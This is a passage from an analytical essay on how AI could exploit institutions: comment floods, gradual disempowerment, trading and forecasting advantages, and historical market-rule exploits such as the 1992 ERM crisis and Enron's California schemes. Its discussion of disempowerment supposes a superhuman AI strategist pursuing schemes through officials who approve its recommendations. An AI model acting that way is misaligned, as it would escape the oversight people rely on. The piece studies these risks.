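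A careful strategist would also look for areas where few people have a reason to investigate, such as corporate tax avoidance. A competitor usually can't sue over another company's tax bill, and many countries keep tax returns confidential, so often only the tax authority is in a position to notice.

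## The view that volume and dependence matter more than cleverness

The arguments so far concern how much an exploiter gains from clever planning. Other writers think AI's ability to save labor matters more. Many institutions work only because using them takes effort, or because they could not run without the cooperation of ordinary people. Cheap, tireless AI could weaken both protections even if it were only competent. If this is right, some institutions are already vulnerable to today's systems, and an advantage in strategy would make them more so.

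### Effort as a filter

When a government plans a new rule, it often holds a public consultation, in which anyone can send in comments. Few people do, because reading the proposal and writing a reply can take an evening. Complaints offices and appeals bodies also rely on most people not bothering, and going to court also means paying filing fees and lawyers. Each of these institutions hires enough staff for the number of submissions it usually gets, so it would have too few if submitting took much less effort.

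Someone who cares only about money will appeal against a decision if

p × V > c,

where *p* is the chance of winning, *V* is what a win is worth and *c* is the cost of appealing. If the chance is 10% and preparing the appeal takes €300 worth of time, only disputes over more than €3,000 are worth pursuing. If AI cuts the cost to €3, anything over €30 is. Even a modest number of extra cases can cause trouble. An office that can decide 1,000 appeals a year and receives 900 keeps up. If 1,300 arrive instead, the backlog grows by 300 a year, and after three years a new appellant waits almost eleven months.

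Not all flooding is exploitation. Some people with good cases used to give up because the forms were too difficult, and an appeals body exists to hear such cases. Flooding becomes exploitation when someone gains by defeating the institution's purpose, for instance by faking public support for a policy or filing masses of objections to delay a regulator's rule.

Effort has also served as a sign that the sender is serious. Narayanan's *AI removes frictions that organizations used to rely on* lists 50 kinds of interaction that AI has made much easier or may soon, from freedom of information requests to insurance claims. The best evidence on the list comes from job applications. Cui, Dias and Ye studied 5 million cover letters on the website Freelancer.com. Using AI raised an applicant's chance of a callback by 51%, but the correlation between a well-tailored letter and a callback fell by 51%.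 Employers began to rely more on applicants' past work, which is harder to fake. A public consultation has no obvious substitute like this, because it is supposed to be open to people with no record.

In April 2026 the Irish body that hears appeals over environmental information stopped accepting them by email, according to TheStory.ie's *Commissioner for Environmental Information stops accepting appeals through email* (2026). Officials had found some AI-written appeals so long that they risked missing the point. Appellants must now use the post or a web form with a word limit, although one official noted that people could still paste AI text into the form. Each appeal also costs €50. By the formula above, a 10% chance of winning would not justify that fee for anything worth less than €500, even if writing the appeal cost nothing. The fee also deters poor appellants. The body's problem was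 longer appeals more than a greater number of them, and it says it has no evidence that automated appeals are a risk.

People can flood an institution with complaints without using AI. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau received 6.6 million complaints in 2025, up from 3.2 million in 2024. The bureau blamed credit-repair firms and social media influencers (Berry, 2026, *CFPB makes changes to complaint portal, citing abuse*).

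### The net neutrality comments of 2017

One of the largest known floods of fake comments also came before modern language models. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on whether to repeal its net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing websites or charging companies more for faster speeds. Four years later the New York attorney general found that nearly 18 million of the comments were fake, as Arbel (2021) reported in *New York Attorney General*.

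An industry group called Broadband for America spent $4.2 million on a campaign that produced more than 8.5 million of the fake comments, at about 50 cents each. It hired six companies to recruit supporters with prizes such as gift cards, according to Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021). Nearly all the recruiters made up responses in the names of real people, and one used personal details stolen in a data breach. Internal documents described the aim as giving the FCC's chairman "volume and intellectual cover" for the repeal. The attorney general found no evidence that the broadband companies knew directly about the fraud, and concluded that they had not broken New York law.

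The other side cheated as well. A 19-year-old student used automated software to submit 7.7 million comments in favour of keeping the rules, and investigators never identified the source of another 1.6 million.

Three of the recruiting companies agreed to pay $4.4 million in 2021. Three more agreed to pay $615,000 in 2023, according to Insurance Journal (2023). The total of about $5 million is slightly more than the campaign cost, but the contractors paid it, not the companies that wanted the repeal. The same investigation found that recruiters had produced more than a million fake comments for other proposed rules.

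The FCC repealed the rules, but the fake comments probably didn't decide the outcome. About 9.3 million of them supported the rules and 8.5 million opposed them, so they would have pushed a regulator that followed the count slightly towards keeping the rules. The chairman already favoured repeal, and the industry was paying to make it look as though the public did too.

In *Grassroots’ Bot Campaigns are Coming* (2021), Farrell and Schneier argued that investigators had caught the fraud because it was relatively crude. They warned that AI would let people produce convincing comments on the same scale.

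### Comment campaigns since then

In June 2025 the air-quality regulator for the Los Angeles area considered rules that would put fees on new gas furnaces and water heaters. It estimated that the rules would prevent nearly 2,500 premature deaths. An agenda item usually attracts a handful of comments at most, but more than 20,000 opposing the rules arrived through CiviClick, a company that advertises AI-powered advocacy. The board rejected the rules by 7 votes to 5. Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision* reports that people inside the agency thought the comments had almost certainly influenced the vote.

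The evidence is weaker than that headline suggests. It is unclear how the campaign used AI. CiviClick says it contacted more than half a million people. If so, genuine responses from 4% of them would account for all the messages. The agency asked roughly 175 senders whether they had written, according to Planning Magazine. Only five replied, and three of them said they had not. Even if those five were typical, a sample that small is consistent with anywhere from about 15% to 95% of the comments being fake. The board also had other reasons to vote no. A federal prosecutor had threatened to sue, and the campaign's organiser says almost 40 local governments opposed the rules. Still, changing two members' minds would have reversed the vote. State lawmakers asked California's attorney general to investigate, according to CleanTechnica's *California lawmakers urge attorney general to investigate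 AI astroturf campaign* (2026).

Similar complaints have come from elsewhere. CleanTechnica's *Advocates call for investigation into AI campaign* (2026) reports accusations that an industry-backed campaign used Californians' identities without their consent. SEJ's *Ohio Grapples With Fake Comments On Clean Energy* (2026) describes seemingly fake messages opposing renewable energy that were sent to officials. Neither gives a reliable count of AI-written comments.

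A British case has better numbers but involved much simpler technology. In 2023 the UK government consulted the public on smoking and youth vaping. Its health department judged 90,835 of the 118,756 responses, or 76%, to be from bots, according to the University of Bath's *Study documents attempt at large-scale bot interference in a public health consultation* (2026). Nearly all of the suspected bot responses opposed restrictions on disposable vapes, while four in five of the remaining respondents supported them. The bots only ticked boxes, and all but two answered just three questions, as Bot Mutiny's *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026) explains. The researchers could not check the department's classification independently. Officials ignored the suspect responses and the ban went ahead. A language model that varied its answers and added a few sentences of opinion would have been much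 harder to filter out.

Until September 2026, an exploiter could inflate the comment count on the US government's website Regulations.gov without fake comments. Anyone submitting a comment could claim to represent up to 999,999 people, and the site added that number to its public count. Marcum and Haddad (2026), in *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, describe a test that raised one count from 310 to over a million. Reporters had cited 500,000 comments on another proposal, which had received about 164,000.

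Inflated counts can mislead the press, but they have less influence on American federal agencies. The law does not require agencies to consider how many comments they receive, as Marcum and Paine (2026) point out in *How Many Comments is a Lot?*, and it puts more emphasis on the substance of distinct arguments. *DOCKET* (2026), a study of 42.3 million comments on federal rules, found little support for the belief that low-quality submissions overwhelm consultations. Commenters contributed specialised knowledge about a third of the time. When agencies rewrote a provision, they adopted commenters' wording in 11–26% of cases.

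So flooding should work best on elected boards and other bodies that treat the number of letters as a measure of public opinion. An agency that weighs arguments can set aside 20,000 copies of the same letter. Writing 20,000 different letters that each make a plausible technical point takes competence but not much strategy, and those would give the agency more trouble because somebody would have to read them all.

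### When institutions need people less

An agency could have AI read the letters, but that would take people further out of the process. *DOCKET* also asked language models how proposed rules should change and compared their answers with real comments. The models mostly made points that governments and industry had made. They rarely made the points raised by unions, advocates or individuals, even when told to write as one of them.

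Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose control of their institutions if a much larger shift of this kind took place. In their view, economies and states serve people's interests partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems need people's labour, taxes and consent. This need is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it.

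In the United States, workers receive about 60% of national income, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Companies make what ordinary people want because those people have money to spend, which most of them earn by working. If AI did the work instead, much of that income would go elsewhere, and companies would have less reason to care what former workers wanted. A company that kept people in charge out of principle would risk losing business to rivals that didn't.

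States have similar incentives. A government funded by taxes gains from educated and productive citizens, and it needs most of them to obey the law voluntarily. It also needs soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders. Kulveit and colleagues point to "rentier states", which get most of their revenue from oil or similar sources. Such governments can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite, and their citizens tend to be less involved in politics. Taxes on AI profits could have the same effect. This could happen as long as AI is cheaper than the people who now do the work, even if it doesn't plot against anyone or outperform the best people.

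Kulveit and colleagues argue that voters and owners can keep legal control while it loses most of its practical effect. A parliament could still have the power to tax AI companies and share out the money, and shareholders could still have the power to replace a management that ignored them, whether human or AI. But politicians might rely on AI to tell them which laws to pass, how to draft them and what the existing law says. If citizens lived on payments from the state instead of funding it, the government would have leverage over them. Companies could use their profits to influence politics and culture, as the tobacco industry did for decades. Ownership may not be enough to keep power either. The English landed aristocracy started the industrial revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs.

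The reply shows how control could weaken, but not how quickly or how likely this is. The aristocracy's decline took generations. Pensioners do little paid work, yet politicians court them because they vote. Norway became rich from oil and stayed democratic, although it was a democracy before it found the oil and has continued to tax its citizens. The last two examples suggest that voting rights can protect people whose labour the state doesn't need, at least while it still needs other people's labour. No country has yet been able to do without most people's labour, so we don't know whether voting rights would protect people in that case.

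A moderately superhuman strategist would face fewer obstacles if less depended on people, because its scheme might need only a few officials who routinely approve what their software recommends.

### Where the three views disagree

- **What better prediction earns.** Easy exploitation requires a small lead to pay well, which Barak and Edelman doubt for long-term plans. Flooding hardly depends on prediction at all.
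- **How much flaws in rules have yielded.** A slightly better searcher gains much only if specialists have left many lucrative loopholes unfound.
- **Whether gains turn into power.** They did for the East India Company, but Patel gives more weight to trust and authority, and Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose power without anyone seizing it.
- **How quickly people detect exploitation and repair the rules.** The Regulations.gov flaw lasted about two months after its public demonstration, whereas the findings on the net neutrality comments took four years.
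- **Whether AI helps exploiters or defenders more.** Schneier, like Barak and Edelman, expects defenders to benefit from the same tools, but a small public office may not have the money or staff to use them.

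## How much better prediction earns in markets

Barak and Edelman argue that foresight helps less the further ahead a planner has to look, which leaves open how much it earns over days or minutes. Financial markets are a good place to study this because every trade is a small prediction with a measurable result.

### The Medallion fund

Medallion, a hedge fund run by the American firm Renaissance Technologies, has the most successful long-term record. The mathematician James Simons founded the firm and staffed it with scientists instead of Wall Street traders. The firm's computers search past prices for patterns that recur often enough to use for mostly short-term bets.

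The Medallion fund returned an average of 66% a year before fees from 1988 to 2018, with no losing years, according to Institutional Investor's *Famed Medallion Fund Stretches Explanation to the Limit Professor Claims*. The figures come from Gregory Zuckerman's 2019 book *The Man Who Solved the Market*, which puts its manager's trading profits at more than $100 billion. The finance professor Bradford Cornell compared the fund with an imaginary investor who always knew when to be in the stock market and when to be out. LeCompte's *Proof of Superior Investment Expertise?* reports that this investor would have earned 39.8% a year, while Medallion's compound return was 63.3% after trading costs. Medallion could beat perfect timing of one market because it held thousands of separate positions and borrowed heavily to enlarge them.

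Investors kept much less than this. *The Greatest Fund Ever?* (Duprey, 2026) puts the fees at 5% of assets and 44% of profits, and the average return after fees at about 40% a year. At those rates, an investor who earned $66 on $100 would pay about $32 in fees and keep $34 of the profit. The long-run average is higher than 34% because Renaissance charged less in the early years. The firm closed the fund to outsiders long ago, so most of its investors are now employees.

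Medallion did not need to win much more than half its bets. Some of its statisticians described bets that worked between 50% and 51% of the time after trading costs, according to Econlib. If every bet wins or loses the same amount and has a 50.5% chance of winning, the chance of being ahead is about 61% after 1,000 bets, 84% after 10,000 and 99.9% after 100,000. On the Elo scale, an expected score of 50.5% is a lead of about three and a half points, which would be hard to notice in a chess match, while a moderately superhuman strategist would have a lead of about 100 points.

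The calculation assumes that bets succeed or fail independently. But shares tend to fall together, so a fund that only bought shares, even thousands of them, would in effect be making one large bet. Medallion avoided much of this problem by betting on some shares to rise and others to fall.

Most professional investors have no measurable lead. S&P Dow Jones Indices, which publishes the S&P 500 index of large American companies, has long found that about nine in ten funds that pick shares in such companies trail the index over fifteen years or more. In 2016 the average hedge fund returned 6.1% while the S&P 500 returned 12%, according to Harvard's *Renaissance Technologies*, although many hedge funds deliberately take less risk than they would by investing in the index. The economist William Sharpe explained in 1991 that because all investors together own the whole market, those who pick shares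 must on average earn the market's return minus their higher costs. Any investor who beats the market therefore does so at the expense of others who trail it.

Luck can't explain Medallion's record, even though it is the best of many thousands of funds. Even if a fund without skill had a three-in-four chance of gaining in any year, only about one in 7,500 would go 31 years without a loss, and that one would be very unlikely to average 66% a year. But other firms also hired scientists and looked for patterns in prices, and none is known to have matched Medallion. So a small advantage over today's traders may not earn an AI similar returns, even though Medallion's advantage was also small.

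### Why large funds earn less

At 63.3% a year, $5 billion would grow to more than $670 billion in ten years if all profits were reinvested. Renaissance instead regularly pays out Medallion's profits to keep the fund from growing. Crossing Wall Street's *The Medallion Fund* put the fund at around $5 billion some seventeen years after it started, and later reports put it at about $10 billion.

The reason is capacity, the amount of money a strategy can use before its own trades move prices too far for it to profit. A buyer takes the cheapest shares on offer first, then pays more for the next ones. A small order barely moves the price, but a large one can raise it to the level the buyer expected it to reach, leaving no profit in buying more.

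Suppose a trader can spot shares that will rise by 0.5%, and every $1 million of buying raises the average price paid by 0.01%. The profit on an order of size *x* is

profit = x × (e − k × x),

where *e* is the expected rise and *k* is the price impact per dollar.

| Size of order | Price impact | Gain left per dollar | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 0.01% | 0.49% | $4,900 |
| $10 million | 0.10% | 0.40% | $40,000 |
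| $25 million | 0.25% | 0.25% | $62,500 |
| $40 million | 0.40% | 0.10% | $40,000 |
| $50 million | 0.50% | 0% | $0 |

The trader's forecast is equally good in every row. Profit is highest with $25 million of capital. At that size, price impact takes half of the expected gain, and adding more capital reduces profit.

The highest possible profit under this formula is e²/4k, so it grows with the square of the expected gain. A rival who could find shares that will rise by 0.6% instead of 0.5% would expect a gain only a fifth larger but would earn $90,000 instead of $62,500, or 44% more. In real markets, price impact usually grows more slowly than the size of the order, roughly with its square root. The highest profit then grows with the cube of the expected gain, and the same rival would earn 73% more. This supports the view that a modest lead can pay well. However, a thousand copies of the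 same AI trading the same shares would share one market's capacity, so extra copies help only if they find different things to trade.

Renaissance's larger funds, which accept outside money, provide some evidence of the effect. They returned 21.5% and 10.7% in 2016, while Medallion returned 25% after much higher fees, according to Morningstar's *Medallion Fund Is Like No Other* (2020). One year is weak evidence, and the larger funds also hold positions for longer, but Simons agreed they had done less well.

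### How quickly other traders catch up

Capacity limits a trader's profit even without imitators. Imitators reduce it further, and academic finance provides a way to measure by how much. Researchers regularly publish patterns that would have predicted which shares did well, such as the tendency of shares that have risen over the past year to keep rising for a while. In *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?* (2016), David McLean and Jeffrey Pontiff followed 97 such predictors through three periods: the years covered by the original study's data, the years between the end of that data and publication, and the years after publication.

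Compared with the original data, returns were 26% lower in the second period, before publication, and 58% lower in the third, after publication. A strategy that made 10% a year in the original data would have made 7.4% and then 4.2%. McLean and Pontiff treat the first drop as an upper limit on how much of the original result was statistical luck, since few investors could yet have read the paper. They attribute most of the further drop to investors who read it and traded on it. Returns fell less where the shares were risky or expensive to trade, which would have made the strategies hardest to imitate.

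So even after someone publishes a trading strategy, markets remove only part of the gain on average. The rest may be worth little, because these returns leave out trading costs. Publication is also the fastest way to lose an advantage. Renaissance, which has been secretive about its methods, stayed profitable for decades.

An AI trader could keep its methods equally secret. But if thousands of firms can rent the same model, many of them will find the same patterns at about the same time, much as if the patterns had been published. A privately developed system, or one that a laboratory keeps for itself, would hold its advantage longer than one anybody can use.

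### How well AI predicts events

Medallion predicts price movements and has millions of past examples to learn from. Elections, wars and central bank decisions offer far fewer examples, and until recently people were clearly better than AI at forecasting them. AI forecasts are usually compared with those of superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments.

ForecastBench, a test that compares AI systems with superforecasters, uses a version of the Brier score. The Brier score is the square of the gap between the forecast and the result, where an event counts as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Half of the questions come from standard data series such as share prices, and the other half come from forecasting sites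 and prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens.

By July 2026, several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on this test, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The best system, from a start-up called Cassi AI, was the first AI to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on the market questions. The institute said that the results fit parity better than superiority, and that its comparison was getting less reliable because its superforecasters had last made predictions in 2024.

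Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects to this comparison. The superforecasters made one set of predictions in July 2024, mostly alone and with little updating, while AI developers kept improving their systems for two years. Superforecasters normally revise their answers and discuss questions in teams, which do better than individuals. Good Judgment has a commercial interest because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the objection is sound. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

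The forecasting site Metaculus avoids the problem by having professionals and AI systems answer the same questions at nearly the same time. It takes the combined forecast of its ten professionals and compares it with the combined forecast of the ten best bots. On a yes-or-no question the bots' score is

100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability),

where both probabilities are for the outcome that happened. Zero means a tie and a negative score means the professionals did better. The seasonal scores come from Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. The last column converts each score into the probability the bots would have given to an outcome that the professionals rated at 60%.

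| Season | Bots' average score | Bots' equivalent of 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | 54% |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | 55% |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | 50% |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.03 | 49% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 59% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 60% |

The professionals' lead in summer 2026 had a p-value of 0.935, meaning that if the two teams were equally good, luck would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time. Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot. Adding more bots made the bots' team worse. All 274 together scored −12.08, so an operator gains nothing by averaging many mediocre systems.

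Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with the AI start-up Preseen, wrote in 2025 that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), de Neufville takes this back and attributes the change mainly to AI's diligence. In half an hour, an AI can do research that would take de Neufville a week. For one question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic, and for another it followed Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travel plans.

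### Whether AI can beat the market price

A trader makes money by knowing something that the price doesn't already reflect, so matching expert forecasters isn't enough. ForecastBench can test for this knowledge because it shows entrants the market price from ten days before their forecasts are due. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) compared 527 entrants with the market. Of these, 442 did significantly worse, and none did clearly better after correcting for the number of tests, since a few entrants would otherwise pass by luck. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. Each beat the market by a margin that would be significant if that entrant were the only one tested.

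This comparison is a little unfair to the entrants, because it uses the price on the day forecasts were due, and they saw an older one. But about three-quarters of the entries on the published leaderboard would have done at least as well by copying the price they were shown. Without a price, ForecastBench's own basic models did hardly better than always answering 50%. With one, they improved greatly but still did worse than the price alone.

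According to Good Judgment, the Financial Times tested one AI system on forecasting the US central bank's decisions. The system matched the market, partly because it relied on market prices for its forecasts. Before the bank cut interest rates at its September 2025 meeting, superforecasters were certain that it would, while market prices implied a probability in the low 90s and the AI's forecast was below 90%.

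A forecaster can be less accurate than the market and still make money. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a system that scored 0.126 on questions from heavily traded prediction markets, while the market price scored 0.111 (lower is better). Combining the two gave better forecasts than either alone, so the AI's forecasts contained some information that the price did not. Suppose a contract costs 60 cents and pays $1 if an event happens. The AI estimates the chance at 70%, but the true chance is 63%. Buying the contract gains three cents on average, even though the AI's estimate is off by seven points and the market's by only three.

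Whether the AI keeps those gains depends on how much it bets. A formula from the physicist John Kelly gives the share of one's money to bet for the fastest long-run growth:

share = (p − q) / (1 − q),

where *p* is the estimated chance and *q* is the price. An AI that correctly estimated 63% would bet 7.5% of its money each time, and after 100 such bets it would typically be up about 21%. One that believed 70% would bet 25% each time and would typically lose about 60%, although every bet was in its favour. *Beyond Forecasting* (2026) tested this layer of decisions by replaying past markets with the same forecasts throughout. Better rules for which bets to take and how much to stake improved the results, although the sample was small.

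### Results with real money

In January 2026, *Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave six leading AI models $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi, an American prediction market. After 57 days, each model had lost between 16.0% and 30.8%. On Polymarket, where the models traded for the second half of that period and could choose from all the markets on the site, they lost 1.1% on average. Models that did more research did no better. The stakes were too small to move prices, so the models' own trades didn't cause the losses by pushing prices against them. But the models had only basic tools, and developers have since released much stronger models.

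Results from trading shares and cryptocurrency are more mixed. AI agents in *When Agents Trade* (2025) often beat buying and holding, but no agent or model consistently did best across all the assets. One agent lost 39% on Tesla shares with one language model and gained 22% with another, but differences that large over a short period are mostly noise.

Forecasting start-ups claim far better results. One founder told Astral Codex Ten that an AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. Another start-up, FutureSearch, claimed to be beating the stock market by 25% with a portfolio meant to be unaffected by whether the market rises or falls. Neither appears to have published audited accounts, so outsiders can't check what they risked, what they paid for computing, or how many other trading accounts they opened that lost money.

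If the Kalshi figure is accurate, luck is an unlikely explanation. With fair bets, no strategy gives someone more than a 35 in 2 million chance, or about one in 57,000, of turning $35 into $2 million. Kalshi has many customers, so a few could have won that much by luck, but a lucky winner would be unlikely to also have a forecasting company.

The founder did not expect to repeat the result, because the AI had already taken most of the easy profits on Kalshi and others with similar systems were competing for the rest. This fits the pattern of capacity and imitation in the stock market, at a much smaller scale. Competition has probably increased since then. *Institutional trading on Kalshi jumped 4,124% in six months* (Chernikova, 2026) reports that hedge funds are testing models there, although an economist attributes most of the growth to parlays, which are bets that several events will all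 happen.

### What unpredictability limits

Narayanan and Kapoor base their prediction about geopolitical forecasting on the idea that trained people are already close to the limit that chance allows. The Metaculus scores are consistent with this so far. The bots improved by almost 19 points between the second quarter of 2025 and spring 2026 and then by about one point, which is too little to distinguish from noise. The prediction will look good if the bots stay level with the professionals through 2027, but if they pull ahead, people were not near the limit.

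Weather forecasts suggest caution about where the limits of prediction lie. Six-day forecasts are much better than they were in 1990, as a reply on Astral Codex Ten points out. Predictions of human affairs surely have some limit too, but nobody knows how far it is from what the best forecasters can do today.

Even if the limit on prediction is close, unpredictability limits accuracy much more than it limits profit. Medallion's bets were almost as uncertain as coin tosses, but they made its owners billions because the fund could make an enormous number of them and had the money to survive the losing ones. A politician who is slightly better than a rival at estimating the chance of winning an election can use that skill perhaps a few dozen times in a career. So Barak and Edelman's argument gives little reason to think markets are safe, since the same small advantage earns money there every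 day. It gives much more reason to think so of institutions where important decisions are rare.

Better prediction earns money, and profits can grow faster than the advantage itself, but price impact and imitators stop them from compounding for long. Trading on a better forecast also usually moves prices closer to what the shares are worth, which is one of the things a market is for, so it isn't exploitation in itself. These profits are therefore weaker evidence that institutions are easy to exploit than they might seem. What someone might do with the money is a greater danger than the trading.

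The AI forecasters' success so far fits the third view best, since their clearest advantage over people is cheap labour. FutureSearch's system made one forecast for Astral Codex Ten in five minutes, using 212 sources, for $8. A person might need hours to find a mispriced contract, and could put only a few thousand dollars into it before the price corrected. An AI that forecasts no better than a good human can still search hundreds of markets a week for such contracts.

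### Predicting events and planning to change them

A planner needs to know how much more likely an event would become if they took one action instead of another. Estimating this is a different skill from forecasting how likely the event is, and AI systems' results on ordinary forecasting questions provide little evidence about how well they compare actions in this way.

The closest thing to a test is the conditional forecast, such as how much more or less likely a stock market crash would be if one party won an election. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts told Alexander that the systems were probably still behind superforecasters on conditional questions. Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead a planner.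 For example, a party may win because the economy is already bad, so a bad economy would tend to follow its victories even if its policies were harmless.

The institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game in which players build civilisations, because researchers can replay it, unlike real history, to separate cause from coincidence. They can reload a saved game, change a single decision and play on many times, then compare the decision's measured effect with what an AI predicted. Nobody knows yet how well skill at predicting these effects carries over to real politics.

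Errors that do little harm in ordinary forecasting can also do more harm in planning. Suppose an AI compares 100 plans that each have a 10% chance of success, and its estimates are typically off by five percentage points. The plan that looks best will usually seem to have about a 22% chance, because it is the one the AI overestimated most. A careful AI can correct for this if it knows how large its errors are, but it learns that only from feedback, which is scarce for plans that take years.

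Planners have an advantage over forecasters because they can make their own predictions come true. A fund that intends to buy ten million shares tomorrow knows something about tomorrow's price that nobody could work out from past data. The price increase caused by its buying is normally a cost, but a fund that also holds options on the same shares might want the price to move.

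## How traders profited from flaws in market rules

Traders can profit without forecasting better than everyone else if a market's rules limit their losses or require someone else to pay. Traders found such rules in a currency system, in two versions of California's electricity market and, if the Indian regulator is right, in a stock index.

### Sterling's exit from the exchange rate mechanism, 1992

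Britain joined the European exchange rate mechanism (ERM) in October 1990. Its members promised to keep their currencies within fixed bands, which was meant to give businesses predictable prices and help countries reduce high inflation. Britain's central rate was 2.95 German marks to the pound. The pound could move 6% either way, so its floor was about 2.78 marks. If it fell that far, the British and German central banks were supposed to buy pounds without limit.

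By the summer of 1992, this promise was hard to keep. Germany had raised interest rates to contain inflation after reunification, while Britain was in recession and needed lower rates. The pound stayed just above its floor, and everyone knew the price at which the Bank of England would have to buy pounds.

This gave speculators a one-sided bet. They could borrow pounds, sell them for marks and wait. If the floor held, they would buy the pounds back at about the same price and lose perhaps 1%. If it gave way, they might buy them back for 10% less. With a probability *p* that the floor would give way, the bet paid on average if

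p × 10% > (1 − p) × 1%,

which is true whenever *p* is above one in eleven, or about 9%. Each sale also made the bet more likely to succeed, because the Bank had to spend more of its reserves buying pounds.

The standard defence is to raise interest rates, which makes the currency more expensive to borrow, but this works badly against a bet that lasts only days. On 16 September the government raised its main rate from 10% to 12% and then announced 15% for the next day. At 15% a year, borrowing pounds for a week costs about 0.3%, and speculators were also earning German interest on their marks. To cancel out an even chance of a 10% fall within the week, the rate would have had to be roughly 250% a year. Sweden, which was defending its own currency that month, raised one of its rates to 500% and still had to give up in November.

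Britain left the ERM that evening. By the end of the month the pound was about 10% below its old floor. The investor George Soros's Quantum Fund had sold nearly $10 billion worth of pounds and made about $1 billion. Soros told The Times in October that the fund had wanted to sell even more.

Papers that the Treasury released in 2005 put the cost to Britain at about £3.3 billion. About £800 million of this was a trading loss on pounds that fell in value after the authorities bought them. Most of the rest was profit the authorities missed by spending foreign currency on pounds instead of keeping it.

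The trades were legal and the government knew about the selling as it happened, so investigators had nothing to detect. Britain recovered none of the money. The speculators defeated the purpose of the exchange rate promise, but keeping it might have cost Britain more than the £3.3 billion it lost. Leaving the ERM allowed Britain to cut interest rates to 6% by January 1993, and the economy recovered.

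Similar attacks have failed. Speculators also sold the French franc in September 1992, but the French and German central banks successfully defended it that month. Such bets are one-sided only while the defender responds as expected, which the Hong Kong authorities did not do in August 1998. Speculators sold Hong Kong dollars, which raised local interest rates and lowered share prices, while also betting that the share index would fall. The authorities bought about $15 billion worth of shares in two weeks. Share prices rose, many of the speculators lost money, and the government later sold the shares at a profit.

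### California's electricity market, 2000–2001

California opened its wholesale electricity market to competition in 1998. The state's two largest utilities sold many of their power plants and had to buy most of their electricity in daily auctions. They resold it to households at fixed prices. When wholesale prices rose above those fixed prices, the utilities lost money on every unit they resold, but their customers had no added reason to use less.

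The market's designers divided the state into a few large zones, each with a single price. Traders submitted schedules a day ahead saying where they would put power into the grid and take it out. If the schedules would overload the lines between two zones, the grid operator charged traders who scheduled power in the crowded direction and paid those who scheduled it the other way, because this relieved the congestion. But the operator based these payments on schedules and could see only its own part of the western grid.

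The energy company Enron found several ways to profit from flaws in market rules. In December 2000 its lawyers described the schemes in a memo, along with the traders' nicknames for them.

In a scheme called "Death Star", Enron scheduled power through California in the opposite direction to the congestion and collected the payment for relieving it. It then scheduled the same power back to its starting point on lines the grid operator could not see. No extra electricity reached anybody, and the crowded lines carried as much as before. If the congestion payment was $20 per megawatt-hour and sending the power back cost $5, a schedule of 100 megawatts would have earned $1,500 an hour.

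In a strategy called "Load Shift", Enron overstated its customers' demand in one zone and understated it in another. This made transmission lines appear congested, which raised the value of transmission rights that Enron owned. The lawyers estimated that Enron gained about $30 million from this in 2000.

Enron used a scheme called "Ricochet" to get around California's price cap on electricity. By late 2000 the cap on power sold inside the state was $250 per megawatt-hour, but in an emergency the grid operator could pay more for imports. Enron bought power in California, sold it to a company outside the state, bought it back, paying the company a small fee, and offered it to California as an import. The cap then no longer applied, even though the power never had to leave the state.

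However, these schemes explain only a small part of what California overpaid. Enron owned few power plants there. The companies that did own plants could raise prices more simply, by keeping some of them switched off. For example, a company that can produce 3,000 megawatts at a cost of $40 per megawatt-hour earns $30,000 an hour when the market price is $50. If it withholds 300 megawatts on a hot afternoon and the price rises to $80, it earns $40 on each of the remaining 2,700 megawatt-hours, or $108,000 an hour. Any company with enough plants for its own output to affect the price can do this, without colluding with anyone or understanding the market better than its rivals.

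In *Measuring Market Inefficiencies in California's Restructured Wholesale Electricity Market* (2002), the economists Severin Borenstein, James Bushnell and Frank Wolak calculated what electricity would have cost if every supplier had bid its production cost. Spending on wholesale electricity rose from $2.04 billion in the summer of 1999 to $8.98 billion in the summer of 2000. They attributed 59% of the increase, about $4.1 billion, to suppliers' ability to raise prices. The rest came from higher production costs, mainly for natural gas, and from the profits that efficient plants would have made even in a competitive market. The method can't distinguish plants that owners held back from plants that had broken down, but other evidence showed that some withholding was deliberate. Reliant Energy paid $13.8 million in 2003 to settle a federal case about shutting down plants for two days in June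 2000 to raise prices.

By early 2001 California had rolling blackouts, and the state was buying power on behalf of the insolvent utilities. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees wholesale power in the United States, had resisted firm price limits for months. In June 2001 it extended limits to the whole western region at all hours, which made Ricochet pointless, and it required plants that could run to offer their power. Prices were back to normal by autumn. The limits were not the only reason, because gas had also become cheaper, Californians had cut their consumption, and the state had signed long-term contracts.

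The authorities had an early warning in May 1999, when Enron scheduled 2,900 megawatts over a line that could carry 15. The power exchange investigated, and Enron settled the matter in 2000 for $25,000, a small sum for learning how the system reacted to impossible schedules. The wider public learned of the nicknamed schemes only when FERC published the lawyers' memo in May 2002, five months after Enron went bankrupt. Three Enron traders later pleaded guilty to crimes connected with the schemes.

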